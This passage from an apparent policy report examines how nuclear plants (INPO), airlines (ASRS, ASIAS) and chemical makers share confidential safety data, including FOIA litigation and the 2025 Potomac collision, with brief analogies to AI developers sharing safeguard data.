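A few early evaluations are in the NRC's public library. INPO's *Evaluation of Cooper Nuclear Power Station* (1981), which covers a plant in Nebraska, is available there in full. The team spent parts of two weeks at the plant in August 1981, presented its findings on 20 August and discussed the owner's replies with managers on 1 October. The report gives no score because it predates the ratings.

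The team judged the plant to be safely run and in excellent physical condition, and praised the owner for keeping workers' radiation exposure among the lowest in the industry. The team's two main criticisms were that seven of the engineering department's 22 posts were vacant and that the plant had not fully carried out its training programmes.

Most of the other findings are small and specific. The binders for emergency procedures were the same colour as all the others, which could slow an operator looking for one in a hurry. The owner replied that it had moved the procedures into red binders with an index. The tags on the control panel were too large, and one hid two sets of indicator lights and a switch handle. The owner promised to look into smaller tags and to roll up the existing ones in the meantime. Operators changing shifts relied partly on random notes and memory to tell each other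 the state of the equipment.

Other findings could have drawn bad press. The procedure for shutting down the reactor from outside the control room left out some important steps, including tripping the reactor before leaving. Many workers had measurable but low levels of radioactive cobalt in their bodies. The levels were far below the legal limits, and the owner suspected the laundry was the source, but INPO thought so many cases still showed a need for better contamination control or breathing protection. A plant manager who expected these findings to appear in the local newspaper might have been less helpful to the visiting team and argued harder over the wording.

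This level of detail made the report useful, and it is lost when an agency censors such a report. In the public copy of INPO's *Evaluation of H. B. Robinson Nuclear Plant* (1981), the space under the headings "Finding", "Recommendation" and "Response" is blank, as is the summary's list of good practices. The introductions to the main sections still include some praise, and readers can learn from them that trainee operators had eight weeks on a simulator and that some unspecified areas needed improvement. According to an NRC (2020) index entry for a group of early evaluations that includes this one, the agency had released "all factual portions" in response to a freedom of information request. It presumably regarded most of the team's judgements, favourable or not, as opinion.

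The blanking was not very thorough. Most of the findings are missing from INPO's *Evaluation of Sequoyah Nuclear Plant* (1981), but the owner's summary in reply is legible and reveals much of what the team must have found. In it, the Tennessee Valley Authority admits to weaknesses in following procedures and says that the plant's experienced managers had become too absorbed in administration.

### How lessons travel between plants

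INPO's evaluations mostly improve one plant at a time. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and operating mistakes so that all plants can learn from them. Members must send the most urgent reports within six working days and the rest within one to three months. INPO's staff look for events that could happen at other plants and write them up for all members on a private website.

These INPO Event Reports come in four levels. The lower two, Levels 3 and 4, describe events and trends without recommending anything. Levels 1 and 2 contain recommendations that every member must evaluate and act on, although this requirement has no basis in law. Later inspection teams check whether the action worked. For example, after sending specialists to a handful of plants with recent fuel failures, INPO issued a Level 2 report in 2019 that required the whole industry to act on recommendations for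 preventing loose debris from damaging fuel rods.

The Cooper report gives an idea of how quickly this worked in the early days. Of the 77 recommendations in the INPO reports the team checked, Cooper had dealt with 24 satisfactorily, 26 did not apply, and 27 were still waiting. The team asked for a better system for handling INPO's recommendations, and pointed out that Cooper already had an excellent one for advice from General Electric, which had built the reactor.

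INPO also passes on successes, which it calls good practices. At Cooper, operators marked abnormal conditions on the control panel with red arrows on magnetic plates, a cheap idea that any plant could copy. INPO did not list things that most plants already did, because listing them would have helped no one. HSE uses "good practice" to mean nearly the opposite, a minimum standard. The compulsory recommendations in INPO's event reports are closer to HSE's meaning. They could serve as a benchmark in the sense used here, at least among members, since every member knows what the recommendations are and someone from outside the plant checks whether it has complied.

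Members promise to keep INPO's reports inside their own companies and to use them to improve their plants, never for commercial advantage. INPO also expects members to keep its documents out of lawsuits, for fear that written criticism will help a plaintiff, but a court can still order a company to produce them. INPO has also had to reduce what it sends to WANO because of American export controls.

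### What the regulator may see and keep

The NRC and INPO have a written agreement that lets the regulator see a good deal, on conditions. The arrangements for each kind of information are roughly as follows:

| Information | Other members | NRC | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on one plant | Not the details | Inspectors may read it at the plant | No, apart from a few old reports |
| INPO's analysis of an event | Yes | Selected documents, in confidence | No |
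| The plant's own legally required report of an event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operating data | Yes | An agreed part | What the NRC publishes |

NRC staff can also watch an INPO inspection if the plant agrees. If INPO finds a breach of the law, it first tells the company, which should report the breach itself. If the company does not, INPO makes sure that the NRC hears about it.

GAO reported in 1991 that the NRC's resident inspectors, who are based at the plants, had to read each evaluation report promptly and record that they had done so. They also had to check that the company had told the NRC about any significant safety problem. They could not take the report away, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action. The NRC had tightened the rules in August 1990 after a congressional subcommittee complained that nobody had reviewed certain INPO reports before the Seabrook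 plant in New Hampshire received its full licence.

Inspectors must read INPO's reports but must not use them, probably because of the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request an agency's records. NRC staff told GAO that their agreement with INPO could not override the Act, and that they would have to release any INPO report in their possession if the law required it. A report that stays at the plant is much less likely to be released under the Act.

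INPO officials told GAO that making the reports public would make plant staff less candid and companies less cooperative, and that INPO would come to resemble a regulator. Their best argument was that a company judged in public against a standard of excellence would appear to have failed, and might retreat to defending its compliance with the legal minimum. This seems plausible, although INPO has an interest in saying so, and GAO reported these views without testing them.

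In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. But the NRC had earlier cut back some inspections because INPO was doing similar work. Special NRC teams inspected the management of ten plants in 1981, but only three to six a year from 1982. The NRC staff responsible thought INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive. However, one purpose of the special inspections had been to judge how effective INPO was, so cutting them also reduced the NRC's check on INPO.

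The NRC still relied on INPO in a second way. It issued about 90 public notices a year to warn plants of possible safety problems, but in about 12 cases over two years its staff decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, for instance, staff dropped a draft notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants after INPO sent out a report on the same fault. This made little difference to the plants, but the public could read only the individual companies' event reports, not the conclusion that the fault might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

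Public Citizen, a consumer group, was much harsher. According to *Energy Daily*'s *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues that INPO had raised in all eight areas it examined. The comparison shows how much information the public was missing, but it is weaker evidence that the NRC was neglecting its job, because INPO criticises things that are legal, such as the colour of a binder.

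The NRC now openly relies on INPO for some purposes. It uses operating data that INPO collects, so plants do not have to report the same figures twice. It also accepts training programmes accredited by an INPO-supported board as meeting NRC requirements. In 2007, each sitting of that board had five members, at most two of them from power companies.

### The court cases over INPO's reports

Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for the reports on plant events that INPO had given the agency. The NRC refused under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. The group then brought a legal challenge.

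Under a 1974 decision, *National Parks v. Morton*, business information was "confidential" only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or substantially harm the competitive position of whoever had supplied it. INPO's members hardly competed with each other, so the argument centred on harm to the government. That harm was not straightforward to show, because the NRC could probably have ordered the companies to hand over the reports. A district judge nevertheless ruled for the NRC in 1990, finding that the agency would be less effective if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality.

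An appeal panel ruled in April 1991, but the full appeal court set that judgment aside and reheard the case (D.C. Circuit, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1991). In August 1992 the full court ruled that the government could keep INPO's reports secret. According to the summary in ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), commercial or financial information that a company gives the government voluntarily is exempt from disclosure if the company "would not customarily release" it to the public. The reports easily met this test. Information that the government compelled a company to provide remained subject to the stricter 1974 test.

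Under the new rule, a regulator and an industry could keep documents from the public by having the industry hand them over voluntarily, without the regulator demanding them. The court answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented and would have kept the 1974 test in all cases.

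The distinction between voluntary and compelled information lost most of its importance in 2019, when the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received from food stamps. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because doing so would not substantially harm the shops' competitive position. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act did not require substantial harm for information to count as confidential. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. The other three justices would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

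A later request shows that this protection can last more than a decade. In December 2019 the NRC (2019) rejected an appeal from a man who wanted old INPO documents that a reactor supplier had cited in 2008. INPO objected to their release "notwithstanding the age of these records", and the NRC withheld them in full. In its letter, the NRC still mentioned INPO's claim that release would cause substantial competitive harm, although a Supreme Court ruling six months earlier had made it unnecessary to show such harm.

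An AI developer could use the same exemption for details of its safeguards, since they are commercially valuable and it normally keeps them private. After *Argus Leader*, the exemption would probably apply even if the law had required the developer to submit those details, unless the agency had made clear that it would publish them. However, since 2016 the Act has also required agencies to foresee some harm from a release before they refuse it, and courts are still working out what that means for business information.

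### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, is the usual example of INPO's success, though it did not begin as one. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. In Rees's account, INPO had spent several years criticising how the owner, Philadelphia Electric, ran the plant, and the company's senior managers had done little about it.

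The shutdown gave INPO much more influence. INPO's president, Zack Pate, judged that the company's recovery plan did not deal with the real problem, which was top management. In January 1988 he wrote to the company very bluntly and made sure its directors knew his view. The chairman and the president both left within months, and the plant restarted in 1989 under new managers.

The NRC could close a plant but could not choose a company's chief executive, whereas INPO could tell the board that the rest of the industry had lost confidence in him. However, INPO's years of private criticism had achieved little until the NRC acted in public. Rees saw the NRC's legal powers as an important reason companies listened to INPO, and the Peach Bottom case supports his view.

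Peer review clearly failed at Davis-Besse, where operators had survived the stuck valve in 1977. In March 2002 workers found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the plant's reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through some six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back water at very high pressure. The corrosion had gone on for several years, and INPO inspected plants about every two years, so its teams must have visited more than once during that time.

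INPO later called this "a defining moment" for the industry and blamed it on a poor safety culture at the plant. It told every plant to discuss the case with its managers and to investigate any abnormal condition that staff could not readily explain, and its teams checked that they did. In 2003 it also began sending specialists to look for this kind of leak. These measures were sensible, but INPO's evaluations should have been able to judge the plant's safety culture, and leaking boric acid leaves visible deposits.

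The NRC missed the hole too. In late 2001 its staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year to look for cracks, but then agreed to let it run until February. Government inspectors had also overlooked a serious weakness there before. GAO describes a failure in the plant's feedwater system in the 1980s that NRC inspectors had not foreseen during a special inspection in 1984. Having two sets of inspectors is less useful than it seems if both trust what the plant's managers tell them, or if each assumes that the other would have noticed a problem.

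### The performance figures

The industry's record has improved greatly since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, according to INPO, the median plant produced above 91% and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. In its account for the NRC, INPO puts median electricity production above 93% at the end of 2024, on a slightly different measure. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO says its plan to halve the number of serious events by 2030 is "proving to be challenging".

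It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO, because every company joined at the start and left no outside plants for comparison. The NRC also imposed many new requirements in the same years, after Three Mile Island. Some poorly performing plants closed, which raised the average without improving any other plant. Large companies bought plants from smaller ones, and INPO's membership fell from 27 in 2007 to 22 by 2025. Companies also had a strong reason of their own to improve, since a plant that runs at 91% instead of 63% sells about 44% more electricity. An AI developer gains nothing comparable when its misuse classifier catches more dangerous requests, so a similar body for AI might have to put more pressure on developers.

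A researcher with access to the ratings could help answer the question by checking whether plants with poor ratings improved faster than others after INPO intervened, and whether the ratings predicted later accidents and shutdowns. The second check is especially interesting because of Davis-Besse. But the ratings are confidential, so outsiders cannot do this work, and most of the evidence for INPO's success comes from INPO. INPO could let an independent statistician analyse the ratings and publish the results without naming any plant.

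## How airlines share safety data without publishing it

US airlines already give confidential safety records to an independent body, which analyses them and releases only agreed results. The arrangement grew out of a crash that a warning from another airline might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. All 92 people on board died.

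The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, describes the errors made on one flight in *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. A controller cleared the flight for its approach when it was 44 miles from the airport, and the crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. The overhead view on their chart gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the side view showed nothing that far from the runway. The captain noticed the higher figure during the descent, and the crew decided the clearance overrode it. The controller thought the crew was responsible for avoiding the ground.

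Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed in the same place. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), United had recently begun to let its crews report safety problems anonymously, and the pilots reported the ambiguous approach. United warned its other pilots, and the FAA learned of the incident too, but nobody had a reliable way to pass the warning quickly to other airlines.

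Better sharing might not have prevented the accident. The FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terms, and investigators listed its failure to resolve the confusion as a contributing factor.

### Reports to a neutral agency

About five months after the crash, the FAA announced a national programme that, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, invited pilots and controllers to report problems to the FAA itself. This plan had a weakness, since the FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences. In August 1975 the FAA agreed that the reports would go instead to NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and grants the immunity, while NASA runs the system and sets its policy.

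Anyone who works in aviation can send NASA a safety report. Reporters put their name and contact details on a separate strip, which NASA's analysts can use to ask them questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and removes other identifying details before adding the report to a public database.

The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years and the report went to NASA within ten days. This immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots can use the stamped strip to prove that they reported in time.

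By 1996, NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports, most of them from airline pilots, and said it had never violated a reporter's confidentiality. It had also issued more than 2,500 alerts, some about problems as minor as ambiguous taxiway signs at one Louisiana airport.

### Employee reports and flight recorders

Airlines later built programmes that give them more detail about their own flights. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report mistakes and violations to their airline and the FAA without fear of legal or disciplinary reprisal. A committee reviews the reports. At PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, the committee includes people from the company, the pilots' union and the FAA.

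Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely downloads measurements such as speed, altitude and flap position from aircraft recorders, and software picks out the flights that went outside normal limits. FOQA can catch errors that the crew never noticed, while a crew's report to the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) can explain why they made an error.

Both programmes have gaps. Some older aircraft cannot record the necessary data. One airline told government auditors that it captured only about 60% to 75% of its monthly flight data because it lacked maintenance staff to download the rest, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). (DOT is the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department.)

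Airlines also worried that anything they gave the FAA would become public under the Freedom of Information Act. Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations, which dates from 2001, lets the FAA promise not to disclose safety information that companies and employees volunteer. The FAA must first find that disclosure would discourage people from providing the information and that receiving it helps the agency do its job. It has done so for both ASAP and FOQA.

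Part 193 still allows some disclosures. The FAA may release de-identified summaries to explain a rule change, and it may disclose information to correct a continuing danger or help criminal investigators. In 2012, Congress exempted this kind of material from freedom of information requests.

These protections do not guarantee secrecy in a private lawsuit. In 2008, a federal court in Kentucky refused to treat a regional airline's ASAP reports as privileged in litigation over a crash that killed 49 people. An AI developer that fears lawsuits would therefore want stronger protection than Part 193 offers before sharing records of how its safeguards failed.

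### How MITRE holds the airlines' data

A single operator often has too few flights to learn much about rare dangers. In AeroSafety World's *Peripheral Vision* (2015), a safety manager explains that 1,000 flights a year is very busy for a business jet operator, but that it is hard to get good statistics from so few. Even a large airline may see a particular dangerous mistake only a handful of times.

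In October 2007, the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to combine the records of many airlines. The FAA chose MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the agency, to hold the data. MITRE says that despite its decades of work with the FAA, it first had to show the airlines that it could protect their data and keep it anonymous.

Each member signs an agreement with MITRE, not with the FAA. Airlines remove their own names and those of their crews from ASAP reports and FOQA data before submitting them. MITRE checks the quality of the submissions and combines them with other sources, such as radar, weather records and controllers' reports. Since 2015, members have also agreed to let MITRE link different records of the same flight, which shows more fully what went wrong.

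A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve each analysis MITRE does. The results go onto a website that only participants can use. Participants may use the results for safety but not for commercial, competitive, punitive or litigation purposes.

A MITRE engineer told AeroSafety World that freedom of information requests for the airlines' records are not an issue because the FAA does not possess them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoided the same problem by leaving INPO's reports at the plants. An FAA analyst said that the FAA could not see data on specific operators, and that no member had ever left because of misuse. Both men were recruiting new members at the time, but membership grew, which suggests that airlines largely believed such assurances.

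MITRE has since used the same model for health insurers, hospitals and carmakers. In 2018, carmakers agreed to a trial in which MITRE's researchers combined data on crashes and vehicles, initially to measure how much automatic emergency braking reduces crashes. Carmakers compete for the same customers, as AI developers do, so this trial is a closer precedent than INPO, which was founded by regional monopolies. However, the carmakers pooled evidence about how well a technology works, which is less sensitive than information about how to build it.

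### Comparing one airline with the rest

ASIAS introduced its first benchmarks in 2010, which let an airline compare its performance with a de-identified industry average. Suppose that 8 in every 1,000 of an airline's landings follow an unstable approach, meaning that the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up when it nears the ground. If the average for similar airlines is 4, the airline learns that it has a problem and that its competitors have found a way to do better, but not which airline is best or what that airline does differently.

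An airline can use numbers to see where to look, but it needs people from other companies to explain the remedy. Members can ask about methods at InfoShare, a closed conference held twice a year, where airlines present their problems and solutions. About 800 people attended each meeting in 2015. The safety manager quoted by AeroSafety World called InfoShare probably the most outstanding part of membership.

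Comparisons also require common definitions. Airlines had been sorting similar ASAP reports into different categories, so MITRE had to translate those categories into one scheme. AI developers would have to do the same for jailbreaks.

An average hides individual companies much better in a group of 45 airlines than in a group the size of the Frontier Model Forum. Suppose that four AI developers run their misuse classifiers on the same confidential test, and a trusted third party tells them that the average catch rate is 90%. A developer that scored 96% can work out that the other three averaged 88%:

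(4 × 90 − 96) ÷ 3 = 88

If three of the four developers compare their scores, they can calculate the fourth developer's score exactly. The third party could reduce this problem by telling each developer only whether it was above or below a fixed standard, but the developer would then learn less about how far it had to improve.

### From private data to public alerts

ASIAS shares its results mainly through two channels. One is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government-industry partnership that began in 1997. CAST studies accidents and other evidence of danger, then agrees on "safety enhancements", such as changes to training, equipment or procedures, which its members put into practice. The other is the FAA's Safety Alerts for Operators, which are public notices that recommend action without requiring it.

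The first ASIAS study looked at why cockpit systems that warn of high ground were giving so many unnecessary alerts in Northern California. Crews may stop trusting a system that often warns them for no good reason. Analysts used the study's findings to locate other places with the same problem, and CAST then adopted three safety enhancements to reduce the alerts.

In 1987, an airliner crashed after taking off from Detroit without extending its flaps, the movable panels that help a wing produce lift at low speed. The crash killed 156 people, and a similar mistake in Madrid in 2008 killed 154. Airliners have an alarm that warns the crew if the flaps aren't set for takeoff, so a crew that forgets them will usually stop in time, and the public may never hear about it. But the flight recorder still logs the position of the flaps, and the crew may explain in an ASAP report what distracted them.

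In November 2014, the FAA published an alert, SAFO 14005, on aircraft that were wrongly set up for take-off. It covered take-offs without flaps and flaps that moved during the take-off run. According to ASIAS, it was the agency's first such alert based on ASIAS information. Any operator could read it, including those outside ASIAS, while the flight records behind it stayed confidential. Airlines could learn from the alert that the hazard was real and current, but it did not give them a level of performance to match.

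ASIAS has produced several more alerts since then. One in 2018 was about crews who used figures for the wrong runway when taking off from San Francisco. Another, in 2021, was about faults in the radio signals that guide aircraft to a runway. Analysts could study these faults only because they had linked different records of the same flights.

The number of lives ASIAS has saved is harder to estimate. Most of the 83% fall in fatal risk that the aviation industry often cites must have had other causes, such as CAST's earlier work and better equipment, although MITRE says that ASIAS is credited with dramatically improving airline safety. CAST reported the 83% fall in autumn 2007, just as ASIAS was starting. AeroSafety World gives the same percentage for 1998 to 2008, but CAST adopted its first measures based on ASIAS only in 2009.

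The safety record after 2007 was also very good. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, no accident to a large US airliner carrying passengers killed more than one person until January 2025. ASIAS may have helped, but fatal crashes had become so rare that it would be difficult to separate its effect from that of everything else airlines were doing.

### The inspector general's findings

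The DOT Office of Inspector General found in 2013 that ASIAS had grown quickly. The program started with seven airlines according to its own history, or eleven according to the inspector general. By 2013 it had 44 airlines, which operated 95% of US airline flights. It had access to more than 136,000 ASAP reports and to recorder data from over 9 million flights.

The 95% figure makes the coverage look more complete than it was. Only 24 of the 44 airlines were providing FOQA data, which covered about 41% of airline flights. MITRE considered the sample large enough to represent airlines in general, but ASIAS had no recorder data for some types of aircraft that made 100,000 or more flights a year. Pilots' reports came from 39 airlines and cabin crews' reports from only four.

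The confidential data had also produced few public measures. Of the 76 safety enhancements CAST had identified since 2007, only five came from confidential ASIAS data. By that count, the airlines' private records had supplemented the older method of studying accidents without replacing it.

The inspector general's main criticism was that most of the FAA inspectors who oversee the airlines never saw any of the confidential data, even as national trends with the names removed. FAA officials said that airlines had never intended the data for surveillance. An inspector who knew that a type of aircraft was having trouble elsewhere could have checked for it at the airline they oversaw. Nuclear inspectors could at least read INPO's report on their plant.

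In a survey that about half of the recipients answered, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS thought access to national trends would improve their oversight. That figure excludes the roughly 37% of respondents who had never heard of the system. The FAA had promised its inspectors this kind of information on national trends by the end of 2010, but had postponed it to December 2015.

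The FAA agreed with the inspector general's recommendations, which included giving inspectors de-identified trends and guidance on how to use them. De-identifying the trends would have kept individual airlines' records private. In a second audit, in 2021, the inspector general found that the FAA had made further progress but still needed to improve how it predicted, ranked and communicated risks.

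### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA collided near Reagan National Airport, the original destination of TWA 514 in 1974. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The jet was about to land on one of the airport's shorter runways, and the helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below an arriving aircraft, or less if it strayed from the river's eastern bank. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the route's maximum.

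The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, soon found that airliners and helicopters had often come close to each other there. NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), an urgent report published that March, counted 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024 in which the aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the same period, or about 62 for each encounter.

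FlightGlobal quoted the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), attributes the count of 15,214 to ASIAS analysts who used radar data. The difference matters because that many reports from worried pilots would have been a much stronger warning than the same number of unread radar records. Pilots had filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls between airliners and helicopters near the airport in almost five years.

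Most of the 15,214 encounters were not near-collisions. They included cases where a pilot could see the other aircraft and was properly keeping clear of it. In 85 of the encounters (by coincidence, the same number as the pilots' reports), the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically, which is a rate of about two a month.

Different organisations held different parts of the evidence:

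| Records | Encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who had access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASRS reports | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Pilots' ASAP reports | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | The airlines concerned and ASIAS |
| Flight recorders (FOQA) | 78 automatic commands to climb or descend, 2021 to 2024 | The airlines concerned and ASIAS |
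| Radar data in the FAA's risk-ranking system | 15,214 within one nautical mile and 400 feet, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
| Radar flight paths | 348 within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA's air traffic organisation |
| The Army's near-miss reports | None | The Army |

ASIAS had the data to spot the danger but was not actively monitoring it, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony that includes the report's full analysis. It relied instead on automatic collision warnings from airliners. These had shown some risk near two bridges, but not close to the runway, because the equipment does not issue commands to climb or descend when an arriving aircraft is below 900 feet. The equipment can still alert pilots to nearby traffic at lower heights, but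 about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record those milder warnings.

This blind spot made a comparison with other airports misleading. Reagan National had 13.9 commands to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. An airline that relied on this measure would have had little reason to worry about the airport. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they compared how often their classifiers raise an alarm, since a classifier that misses a whole class of attacks will also raise reassuringly few alarms.

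PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, but the figures took three to six months to appear. PSA had no access to the FAA's radar measurements and did not identify a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data and did not participate in ASIAS, although 15 helicopter organisations did by 2024. Radar records later showed that about half of the helicopter flights along the stretch of river where the collision happened had exceeded the height limit at least once.

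Helicopter operators were often unaware that they had set off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. Others might have done the same, but the FAA had no established process for telling them. A de-identified summary would not have been enough to notify them, because someone has to know which helicopter was involved to contact its operator.

The FAA failed to act even though its air traffic organisation had access to nearly all the evidence, so poor sharing does not explain the failure. Between June 2022 and May 2025, its risk-ranking system flagged 874 encounters in the area for review, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Controllers at the airport had proposed moving or removing the helicopter route after a near-collision in 2013, but more senior managers did not adopt the idea.

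NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the placement of the route first among the causes, along with the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on earlier recommendations. As with TWA 514, the FAA already had enough information to act. The report lists the "absence of effective data sharing and analysis" among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

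The NTSB recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in a near-collision and create a public database of close encounters, with an objective definition of what counts as one. It also asked the inspector general to audit data sharing at air traffic control facilities and publish the results. At the time of the collision, outsiders could do little to check the FAA's judgement, and even the NTSB needed an agreement with the ASIAS board to see the combined radar figures.

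A public database of this kind need not undermine the confidential programmes. Pilots might stop filing ASAP reports if they expected them to be published, but radar tracks aircraft whether or not pilots file reports. The FAA could therefore publish where and how often aircraft come too close to each other while keeping the pilots' reports private.

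## Chemical makers and offshore drillers with weaker sanctions

American chemical makers also agreed to share good practice, but they faced far weaker sanctions than nuclear companies if they ignored it. Their programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched its own version in October 1989.

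The chemical industry had a strong reason to police itself, as the management scholars King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. As with nuclear plants, few people distinguished one company from another.

All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, and members could exchange experience at thousands of meetings a year. But the codes prescribed activities and let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper.

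Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

### How members compared with non-members

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, which publishes the figures. They studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

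The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. They classed a plant as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than predicted, and as improving if that gap shrank the following year.

Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than their peers. From 1990 to 1996, they also improved more slowly than non-members. The finding of slower improvement is fragile, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That stricter test is also weak, since it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither test found evidence that members improved faster.

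The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members, possibly because Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

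King and Lenox blame opportunism. Some companies could join to hide among cleaner ones, and others could adopt the codes formally but skip the expensive work. Companies also had a legal reason to join, since they could argue, if sued after an accident, that they had followed accepted practice. British courts give weight to this argument, so an AI safety code could attract members for the same reason.

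The emissions data show that members did not improve faster, but not why. Codes without targets might have achieved little even if every member had been sincere. King and Lenox point out that INPO had fewer companies, less competition among them and a powerful regulator behind it. They suggest that industry programmes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other.

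### Outside certification and later studies

By 2002, the chemical industry had tightened Responsible Care by replacing its codes with a management system and adding a security programme with mandatory outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

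Certification replaces companies' self-assessment with an outside audit of their management systems. However, the auditor mainly checks whether a company sets goals and follows its own procedures, so a company with modest goals can pass.

In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies covering 1988 to 2001, before the certification requirement. One found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The other found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

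These results are compatible if companies learn most readily from each other when doing so benefits them. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. AI developers may need little pressure to share ways of protecting model weights, because a theft hurts the developer directly. Misuse filters are more like pollution controls, because most of the harm from a misused model falls on other people.

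### Why the oil spill commission wanted an INPO

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. About 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, noted that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies worked in both places, so some of them presumably knew safer methods than they were using in the Gulf.

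The commission particularly criticized the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both lobbies for the oil industry and writes its technical standards. The government had copied many of those standards into its regulations. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety proposals were increasingly a "lowest common denominator" that almost any company could meet.

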